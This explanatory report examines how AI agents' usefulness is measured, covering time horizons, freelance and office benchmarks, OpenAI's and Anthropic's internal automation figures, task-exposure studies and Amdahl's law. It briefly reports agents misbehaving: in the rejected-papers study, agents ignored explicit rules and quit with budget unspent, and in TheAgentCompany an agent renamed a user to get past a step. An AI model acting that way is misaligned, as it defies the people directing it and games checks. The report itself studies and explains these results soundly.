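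The researchers then asked whether AI use is lower where the steps suitable for AI are scattered. They merged neighbouring suitable steps into one task and divided the number of tasks by the original number of steps. An occupation with five steps, of which two neighbours suit AI, would have four tasks and a score of 0.8. Among occupations with the same share of suitable steps, a higher score means those steps are more scattered, and a score 0.1 higher went with a share of AI-done steps 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. History teachers, sales engineers and firefighters' supervisors each have 25 steps, 32% of them suitable for AI, but AI use was higher where the suitable steps were closer together. The researchers found this relation when they counted steps for which AI would need additional software as suitable, but found no clear relation with a stricter definition.

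The third test compared similar steps in different occupations. A step was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the step just before it was, and likewise for the step just after it. When the researchers compared only steps within the same detailed work activity, such as two kinds of report writing, the difference fell to 4 or 5 points. In that comparison, steps two places away made no clear difference. This suggests that the link between neighboring steps is not only due to some occupations using AI for everything, because then the more distant steps should matter too.

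Demirer and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and their results could have another explanation. A language model ordering tasks may place similar ones side by side, such as drafting a report and drafting its summary. People who use Claude for one will probably use it for the other, even if this doesn't reduce the checking they do. Shuffling the tasks can't rule this out, because it separates similar tasks too. The order is also uncertain, because when the researchers worded the request differently, the new sequences agreed with one another on the order of only about four in five pairs of tasks, although the main results held. The index doesn't record whether anyone checked the work between two steps, so a run in these data isn't necessarily a chain in the model's sense.

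### When a weak step belongs in the chain

An invented example shows how the time spent checking can change the best way to divide work between a person and AI. Once a month the bookkeeper reconciles a supplier's statement in three steps: she copies its entries into a spreadsheet, works out why they differ from the firm's records, and writes a reply to the supplier. Each step takes her 20 minutes by hand. AI succeeds at the three steps 90%, 35% and 90% of the time. Its running time counts as zero, and she repeats failed runs until one succeeds. Checking a single step takes eight minutes, and checking the finished reply against the statement and the firm's records takes nine.

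Considered alone, the second step should stay with her, because AI with a check would take 8/0.35, or 22.9 minutes on average. The results for the whole workflow are different:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 20 + 20 + 20 | 60 minutes |
| AI with a check after each step | 8/0.9 + 8/0.35 + 8/0.9 | 40.6 minutes |
| Second step by hand, AI with a check for the others | 8/0.9 + 20 + 8/0.9 | 37.8 minutes |
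| One AI chain with a check at the end | 9/(0.9 × 0.35 × 0.9) | 31.7 minutes |

The full chain is fastest even though it succeeds only 28% of the time and needs three or four attempts on average. It would stay faster than the mixed arrangement if AI succeeded at the second step at least 29% of the time. Giving AI that step on its own would be worthwhile only if the success rate were above 40%. Between 29% and 40%, the step is worth giving to AI only because AI also does the steps on either side.

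The advantage disappears if checking the whole chain takes more than 10.7 minutes. It also depends on her catching every failure. If she missed one bad result in ten, about a fifth of the replies she accepted from the chain would be wrong, because so many attempts fail. In the mixed arrangement, about 2% of replies would contain an undetected AI error.

Repeating failed runs may not work either. As METR's results for GPT-5 showed, an agent often succeeds every time at one task and fails every time at another. If the same happened here, running the chain again on a difficult statement would be useless. She might try it once and do all three steps by hand whenever it failed, which would take 52 minutes on average. Trying AI once on the first and third steps, and doing the second herself, would take 40. (If she followed a failed chain with that mixed arrangement instead, the average would be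 about 39 minutes, so the chain would have almost no advantage.)

The order of the steps also matters. If the supplier had to answer a question after each step, AI couldn't run all three together, and the bookkeeper would take back the second step. AI's scores would still be 90%, 35% and 90%, so a firm could not tell from the scores alone which steps to automate. It would also need to know the order of the steps and how long the checks take.

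## How agents do on whole projects and in daily use

The bookkeeper could work out the best way to handle a supplier's statement because handling it took only three steps and she knew AI's success rate on each. Nobody has such figures for most projects. Researchers can instead give an agent the whole project and judge the result, or look at what happens when people give agents their ordinary work.

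### Freelance projects and a simulated office

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, product animations, small video games and data dashboards. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Human evaluators compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

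In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Many failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or deliverables with missing parts. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. METR's original curve for that model would predict a success rate of about 38%, or ten times as high, on tasks that take people 11.5 hours.

Length therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores. Many of the projects require a 3D model, a video or a drawing, which an agent may be able to produce but not check as a designer would. On GDPval, where more of the deliverables are documents and spreadsheets, experts had rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than professionals' work in nearly half of comparisons. Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out some of the difficulty of freelance work, because it excludes projects that require talking to the client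 or working in a team.

TheAgentCompany, a test that Xu and colleagues published in December 2024, simulates a small software firm with its own file storage, project tracker and chat program. Language models play the other employees, and an agent may have to ask one of them for a missing figure before it can fill in a form. The 175 tasks cover software, project management, data science, human resources, finance and administration.

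Each task has checkpoints worth points. The full score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score for a task is the average of the share of points earned and a second number, which is 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 if it didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an early full score of 24% and a partial score of 34.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 30.3% and 39.3%.

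Rearranging the formula shows how far the agents got on unfinished tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have earned an average of 48.3% of the available points per task (2 × 39.3 − 30.3). Finished tasks account for 30.3 percentage points, so the remaining 69.7% of tasks earned about a quarter of their points on average. Most failed tasks were far from complete, and a person taking over would have had most of the work left to do.

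The agents did much worse on finance and administration than on software, although most people would find the office tasks easier. Some agents also had trouble dealing with colleagues. One couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name.

### Computer use and a vending machine

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop software, for example by changing a setting or moving figures between a spreadsheet and a document. A program then checks the state of the computer. When the test appeared in 2024, people completed 72.4% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. By February 2026, Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version, so the test could no longer distinguish leading models from people.

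Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, uses longer tasks and scores full and partial completion separately, a distinction that matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that completes nine of ten parts of a month-end close but leaves the accounts out of balance would get a partial score of 90% and a full score of zero. The partial score is a reasonable guide to the agent's usefulness if the bookkeeper can see which part is wrong and fix it, but the full score is closer if she has to go through all ten parts to find the error.

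None of these tasks lasts long enough for an early decision to cause trouble weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was designed to last that long. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay $2 a day in fees. Each step is simple, but a run can last months of simulated time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had runs that went wrong, typically when it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and didn't recover. These failures weren't clearly related to when the model's memory filled up.

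A harder version, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with about $8,000, while Andon Labs, which created the test, estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. A score in dollars can keep rising as agents improve, but it has no pass mark, so it doesn't show whether an owner would keep using the agent.

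| Test | Unit of work | Judge | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project, median 11.5 hours | People, against the freelancer's deliverable | 2.5% (October 2025) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| TheAgentCompany | An office task with colleagues to consult | Checkpoints, mostly scored by programs | 24% full, 34.4% partial (December 2024) | 30.3% full, 39.3% partial (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
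| OSWorld | A short task in desktop software | A program that checks the computer's final state | 12.2% (April 2024) | 72.7% (Claude Opus 4.6, corrected version) |
| Vending-Bench | Months of running a small business | Money at the end | $2,218 (February 2025) | about $8,000 (Claude Opus 4.6, harder version) |

All these results come from models released before the middle of 2026, so the table is a better guide to how the tests differ than to what agents can do now. The rows also can't be ranked by difficulty, because a client's acceptance, a set of checkpoints and a bank balance are different standards. The largest gain came on OSWorld, which has the shortest tasks and uses a program to check them.

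### How OpenAI scores its own research work

These tests all use work selected for testing. In September 2026, OpenAI published internal success rates from January to July for tasks its researchers had given to coding agents because they wanted the work done. The rates are grouped by how long a person would need for each task.

An AI classifier, set up as an agent, assessed the sessions. The human times were estimates, since nobody had timed people doing the same tasks by hand. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. It also dropped any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

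Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rates substantially. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, clearly succeeds at 35, clearly fails at 35 and has no clear result on 30. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The tasks without a clear result probably include much of the open-ended work, such as choosing between two explanations of an experiment, and the models METR tested did worst on tasks that needed judgment.

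In the six months before the September report, people also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. An intervention could be a short clarification or a correction that saved the whole task, and these imply very different amounts of human work. A success rate that includes these tasks measures what a researcher and an agent achieve together.

OpenAI nevertheless announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows supervision, so a system can meet it while failing most tasks of that length when working alone.

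### Twice the success rate in seven months

In the November update, OpenAI reported that agents' estimated success rate at completing two-to-four-hour tasks on their own doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The averages cover kinds of work with very different results. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with further figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad areas of work and others are specific tasks.

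| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Two kinds of coding are at the bottom, even though coding is usually considered AI's strongest field. A likely reason is that code for a large internal system has to fit with everything already in it, much of which the instructions don't mention. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, mostly requires noticing when a number goes wrong.

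These differences make the growth harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The September report offers some support for this, since agents' output grew notably between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

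Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work: monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for running finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 36%. If its share rises to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved. The real change in the mix was probably smaller, and output isn't the same as the number of tasks, but OpenAI could settle the question by reporting success rates over time for each kind and length of task.

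Researchers can also shift the other way, towards harder work, as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI's staff said they were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90% on routine tasks and from 20% to 40% on difficult ones. If the share of difficult tasks also rises from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate falls from 68% to 60%. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still get harder.

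### From success rates to a horizon

METR's type of curve can convert OpenAI's figures into rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour group is 2 hours 50 minutes, and the midpoint of the next group is 5 hours 40 minutes. These midpoints are exactly one doubling apart, so the slope β is the difference between the two groups' log-odds.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
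| Log-odds of success, 2–4 hours | −1.21 | −0.16 |
| Log-odds of success, 4–8 hours | −1.90 | −0.62 |
| Slope β per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October slope is close to the 0.41 that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.5, and the 80% horizon is again far shorter than the 50% horizon.

As on METR's suite, the apparent speed of progress depends on whether one uses the 50% or the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third.

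Neither 80% figure is reliable, though, because both are far shorter than the shortest tasks used to calculate them. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% or 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 or 13 minutes, respectively. The growth from 13 to 16 minutes could therefore be due to rounding alone. Agents clearly improved on tasks of several hours, but the results from these two groups aren't enough to tell whether agents also became more dependable on short ones.

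### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the fuller charts to compare horizons at work with horizons on benchmarks. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

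Naam's 16 minutes is longer than OpenAI's data directly imply because Naam raised the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The 16 minutes calculated above includes no such allowance, so the match between the two is partly a coincidence.

For the benchmark side, he starts from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. Among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index. He can therefore estimate a horizon for a newer model that METR has not tested. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure.

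Naam also considers two higher projections. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, was more than a hundred times too high by Naam's measure.

He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its size. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months. If horizons grow more slowly at work than on benchmarks, the delay gets longer each year and may never end. But the evidence for slow growth is the weakest part of the comparison, because it covers only four months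 and relies on 80% horizons, which are sensitive to small errors.

The 33-fold gap in length also makes the difference in success rates seem larger than it is. At the length where the benchmark estimate predicts 80% success, agents on the October curve would succeed about 28% of the time. That is still a serious overestimate, but the gap in length is so large because the curve is flat, so success rates change little as tasks get longer.

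### Why work lags behind the benchmarks

Insiders are faster than METR's contractors, perhaps by as much as ten times. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would take, the same task would count as longer on METR's scale. A tenfold correction would leave a gap of about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. At OpenAI, that gap corresponds to a success rate of about 64% instead of the expected 80%. If OpenAI's researchers are only three times as fast as contractors, an 11-fold gap remains. The correction depends on whose speed the classifier's estimates of human time reflect.

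Part of the gap also comes from extrapolation. The last measured 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and his estimates for later models run from six to nine hours. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the measured four hours. This comparison probably understates the gap, since OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

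Requests at work are also less complete than benchmark instructions. The bookkeeper might ask an experienced colleague to "sort out the haulier's account", and the colleague would know that the haulier often bills twice for the same delivery. An agent would have to find this out or ask. If it guesses wrong, this counts as a failure, although a contractor who didn't know the haulier might have made the same mistake. Naam's adjustment covers some of these cases, but he also thinks messy requests are a normal part of work and that a good measure should include them. He is right if the measure is for an employer who wants to know how an agent will handle the requests people actually write.

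People may also lower the success rate by giving agents work that a benchmark would never include because nobody knows whether it can be done. They may raise it by keeping for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail. These two effects can't be separated in OpenAI's data.

Google's own conclusions are closer to Naam's than to the most ambitious forecasts. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Yet Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. The score and the nine-minute horizon measure different tasks and perhaps different models, but anyone who had seen only the score would have expected agents to manage much longer work inside Google.

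### What researchers gain from agents that often fail

Agents that fail on half of all two-to-four-hour tasks can still be very useful, and OpenAI's researchers use them heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's agent use came to about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and just over $600 in mid-August. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower.

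Researchers also ran many agents at once. By October, each researcher's agents ran for an average total of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This running time includes failed attempts. At their daily peak, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at the same time, and over a tenth had at least 16.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 out of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These answers are hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Still, the answers suggest that agents are valuable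 for more than the tasks they finish alone.

Even when an agent doesn't finish a task, it can save time by finding the faulty file or writing a first version that a researcher then repairs. It can also try several approaches that nobody would have had time for. The time needed to check the agent's work limits these gains. According to TechRadar, researchers said that seemingly complete work could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct.

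The agents did little to set the direction of the research. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output in the September data. When OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from, they credited people with all of them, though the models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher believed people were better at choosing which ideas to pursue but had no confidence that this would last.

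### Two rejected research papers

Research projects that people have already completed test this kind of judgment more directly. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

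The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows the same path as a real study. The answers aren't online, so the agent can't have memorised them, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

The agents did all the engineering, from writing the code to running the experiments, but the authors firmly rejected both papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

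The trouble began with the agents' early decisions. They proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI-generated reviews included many of the problems that the authors later pointed out, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying a different approach.

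More time or money would probably not have helped. Both runs ended hours before the deadline with less than half of the model budget spent, although the agents could see what remained and had been told to use it. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be, none of which takes much scientific taste to follow.

Two projects are too few for a success rate, and the reviewers may have judged the results harshly because they knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had chosen. But harsh reviewing doesn't explain why an agent stopped with half its budget unspent. The engineering tasks mostly succeeded, but the project still failed because the agent also had to choose what to test, and every later step depended on that choice.

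### Bun's port in 11 days

Agents can also finish very large projects when the goal is fixed in advance. In July 2026 one engineer directed agents in porting Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and finished in 11 days. A port rebuilds software in a different form, usually another programming language, without changing its behaviour. The old version of Bun therefore defined what the new one had to do, and the project's existing tests could check whether it did.

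Tests of this kind can in effect turn one very long task into many short ones. Suppose a port has 100 parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. With no check until the end, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If a test finds each faulty part and the agent retries only that part, it needs about 111 attempts in all, on average. These figures assume that failures are independent and that a second try can succeed where the first did not.

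Google reports a similar use of its own model. According to Business Today, Argon agents are helping to move large programs from the languages C and C++ to Rust, including projects of more than 800,000 lines. This claim doesn't show how much of the work the agents did alone.

Bun's port can't be turned into a time horizon either. The engineer was involved throughout, so the 11 days measure a person working with agents, and no comparable team has done the same port without agents. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the new code is easy to maintain, as the rejected SWE-bench repairs illustrate.

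The bookkeeper's firm could benefit from the same conditions if it moved to a new accounting system. An agent could transfer six years of records, compare every account's balance in the two systems, and use any differences to find entries that needed rechecking. Before the transfer, somebody would have to decide whether to organise the accounts differently in the new system, because the agent couldn't determine that from the old books.

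## Measuring a job by the share of its tasks that AI does

Someone can judge whether an agent did well at moving a firm's books to a new accounting system, because that project has an end point. A bookkeeper's job is ongoing, and researchers rarely test AI on a whole job. Instead, they usually list an occupation's tasks, score each one for what AI can do, and add up the scores to get a percentage. This percentage is only a rough measure of how close AI is to doing the job, because it depends heavily on the method and even a job with a high percentage may still need a person.

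### From a list of tasks to a percentage

The calculation is a weighted average:

share = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is a task's score, from 0 if AI can't do it to 1 if it can, and w is the task's weight. Researchers have to decide how much credit to give when AI does part of a task, and whether the weights should reflect importance, working time or neither.

Suppose the bookkeeper's 40-hour week consists of five tasks:

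| Task | Hours a week | Importance (1–5) | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts | 16 | 4 | All of it |
| Coding invoices | 8 | 3 | All of it |
| Preparing reports | 8 | 4 | Part of it |
| Answering suppliers and colleagues | 5 | 4 | None of it |
| Watching for fraud and errors | 3 | 5 | None of it |

The share of her job that AI can do then depends on the weights and on how the report-writing counts:

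| Weights | Partial help counts as 0 | As one half | As 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Importance | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Working time | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The answers range from 35% to 80%, even though everyone agrees about what AI can do. Studies that rely only on O*NET can't calculate the figure in the bottom row, because O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take.

### How two studies reached 47% and 9%

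In the best-known disagreement of this kind, Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated 9% for the OECD countries in 2016. According to Epoch AI's review, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated in the near future. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the answers from nine O*NET ratings of skills that were difficult for AI, in perception and manipulation, creativity and social intelligence. They used the model to score all the other occupations too. Everyone in an occupation that scored above 70% counted as being at high risk.

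Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different things. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores. This gave each worker a separate risk, and only 9% of workers had a risk above 70%. They pointed out, for example, that Frey and Osborne had put the risk for bookkeeping clerks at 98%, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

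The cut-off at 70% makes the difference look larger. If 100 bookkeepers have an average risk of 72% and each is assigned that average, all 100 are at high risk. But if 20 have a risk of 96% and the other 80 have a risk of 66%, the average is still 72% and only 20 are at high risk. Varying the risk within an occupation could also have raised the total number at high risk, by identifying vulnerable workers in occupations with low averages. It lowered the total because many people in supposedly high-risk occupations reported tasks that seemed hard to automate.

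Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so the 9% isn't an independent check on the 47%. If the AI researchers misjudged what machines would be able to do, both estimates contain the error. Both also predate large language models, so they are now useful mainly for showing how much the unit of analysis matters.

### What an exposure score counts

After ChatGPT appeared, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) rated O*NET's tasks again. It called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. A second category covered tasks that would meet this standard only with additional software built on the model. People familiar with language models and GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and their ratings agreed closely.

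Workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster with a language model alone, and about half with the additional software. A middle estimate counted tasks that needed the software as half exposed. By that measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

None of these percentages measures the share of work that AI can take over. If AI halved the time the bookkeeper needs for each of her tasks, her exposure would be 100%, but she would still spend 20 hours a week doing them all. The scores are also an outdated guide to AI's capabilities, because the raters judged GPT-4-generation models and guessed what software would follow.

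Other researchers have scored exposure by using AI test results or by matching the wording of patents with task descriptions. Epoch AI compared the methods across occupations and found "remarkably little agreement". The AI-focused methods did share one result, that managers and professionals were more exposed than older measures of automation had suggested. Disagreement about which jobs are most exposed is a more serious problem than disagreement about the total, because changing the cut-off or weighting can't always fix it.

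### Counting the tasks people bring to Claude

Records of AI use avoid some of this guesswork. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and counts how many of each occupation's tasks appear. In the first report, from February 2025, AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in about 4%. The 36% figure rose to 49% when data from all the reports through January 2026 were combined.

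A combined count like this can rise but not fall, because a task stays on the list once enough people have used Claude for it. The count also doesn't show how many people in the occupation use Claude for a task. If one bookkeeper in fifty asks Claude to help code invoices, the task can count for the whole occupation, even if the other 49 code theirs by hand.

The presence of a task in Claude conversations also doesn't show that Claude did it well. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) added measures of success, difficulty and autonomy to the index, using conversations from November 2025. It then recalculated how much of each occupation Claude could perform, weighting each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job. This changed which jobs appeared exposed. Claude was proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, for example.

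This is closer to what an employer wants to know, but Claude produced the success measure by answering questions about transcripts of its own conversations. A transcript may not include errors that the user finds later, such as a wrong tax figure in a set of accounts. Anthropic also found that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that take people longer, so an occupation could have many tasks in the index and still depend on a few long ones at which Claude often fails.

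### Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks

O*NET has to cover the whole economy, so it can't describe any one job in detail. Its nearest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything such a researcher does. In 2026, Gradient Updates, an Epoch AI newsletter for staff members' own views, proposed a more detailed list for AI research alone.

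They divided the work into six categories covering the research cycle, then divided those into subcategories, and the subcategories into over sixty tasks. The fourth category, "Run", contains subcategories for monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping finished models available to users. Monitoring runs means watching a training or evaluation run, catching problems, and getting the run back on course.

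They listed parts of a task separately if AI would plausibly automate them at very different times. They divided the work more finely where it needs research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage this. This rule is sensible for tracking progress, but it affects any percentage calculated from the list, because splitting one difficult decision into four tasks gives it four times the weight in a simple count.

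The writers rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how much they thought current AI automates it. They called these ratings subjective and invited researchers to correct them. The ratings are also ranks, and the step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the step from 0 to 1, so an average can mislead. It can also hide differences between tasks. Ten tasks rated 3 have the same average as five rated 5 and five rated 1, but in the second case AI does half of the tasks with little or no help and contributes little to the rest.

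Even perfect ratings would not show which tasks must be automated before AI can do research without people. The writers give the example of summarising a study's main findings in a memo, which human researchers need but AI systems might not if they can share results in other ways. They also acknowledge that AI might make progress in a way that doesn't resemble human research, which a list based on how people work now would miss.

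### The 26% of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic has used a similar scale on its own work. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. The upper levels are the ones that matter for the published figures:

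| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use |

Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration under close direction) or AL4 (Claude leads), so at least 64% was at AL3. None of the work measured had reached AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the 90% figure as the share on which Claude collaborates with staff, but it includes the 26% that Claude leads.

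Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work, so both the evidence and the ratings came from the company being measured. The records may also leave out decisions that people made in conversation, which would make Claude's part look larger than it was.

The share can also rise quickly without a dramatic change in what Claude can do. Work counts towards the 26% only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement can add a lot of work at once if much of it was just below AL4. For example, if a third of the work in February needed slightly too much direction to qualify, a small improvement could raise the share from almost nothing to a third. Publishing the share at every level for each month would show whether this happened.

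An outside assessment suggests that work below AL4 matters a great deal. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work.

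A rough calculation supports this. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, research would have sped up by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. To reach a factor of two, people would also have had to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. The comparison is loose because faster progress on benchmarks isn't the same as more research work, and AI didn't cause all of the acceleration. But people spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, so assistance on the rest probably matters even more than the calculation suggests.

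Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### When AI makes 80% of the work free

The same kind of calculation shows why a large share of tasks can leave a job in place. If AI speeds up a share s of someone's working time by a factor of k and the rest stays the same, her output rises by a factor of:

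1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the most generous version of the bookkeeper's table, AI does 80% of her work by time. Even if that work took her no time at all, she would still need eight hours a week for the rest, so her output could rise at most fivefold. If checking AI's work took a quarter of the time she used to spend doing that work herself, k would be 4 and her output would rise only 2.5-fold.

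The last few percentage points therefore matter most. Raising the share from 80% to 90% doubles the limit from five to ten, and raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the limit from 50 to 100. At 100% there is no limit, and the job no longer needs a person.

At the kitchen-equipment firm, a person still has to do the remaining eight hours a week. But a company with fifty bookkeepers like her would need only ten for the same amount of work. By this argument, AI can't replace the last ten, but the other forty could still lose their jobs unless the company finds much more bookkeeping for them to do.

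Anthropic has run into this kind of limit. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its systems in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but it still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint, which Anthropic described as an example of Amdahl's law.

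The law assumes that people keep doing the parts of the work in the same proportions. Kwa notes that if programmers spend half their time on things other than coding, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of that other work, even infinitely fast coding can only double the amount of code they produce. A company whose code output grows tenfold must therefore be using code differently, perhaps by testing many product ideas it would once have rejected on paper. The company benefits from this, but by much less than tenfold if most of the extra ideas are bad.

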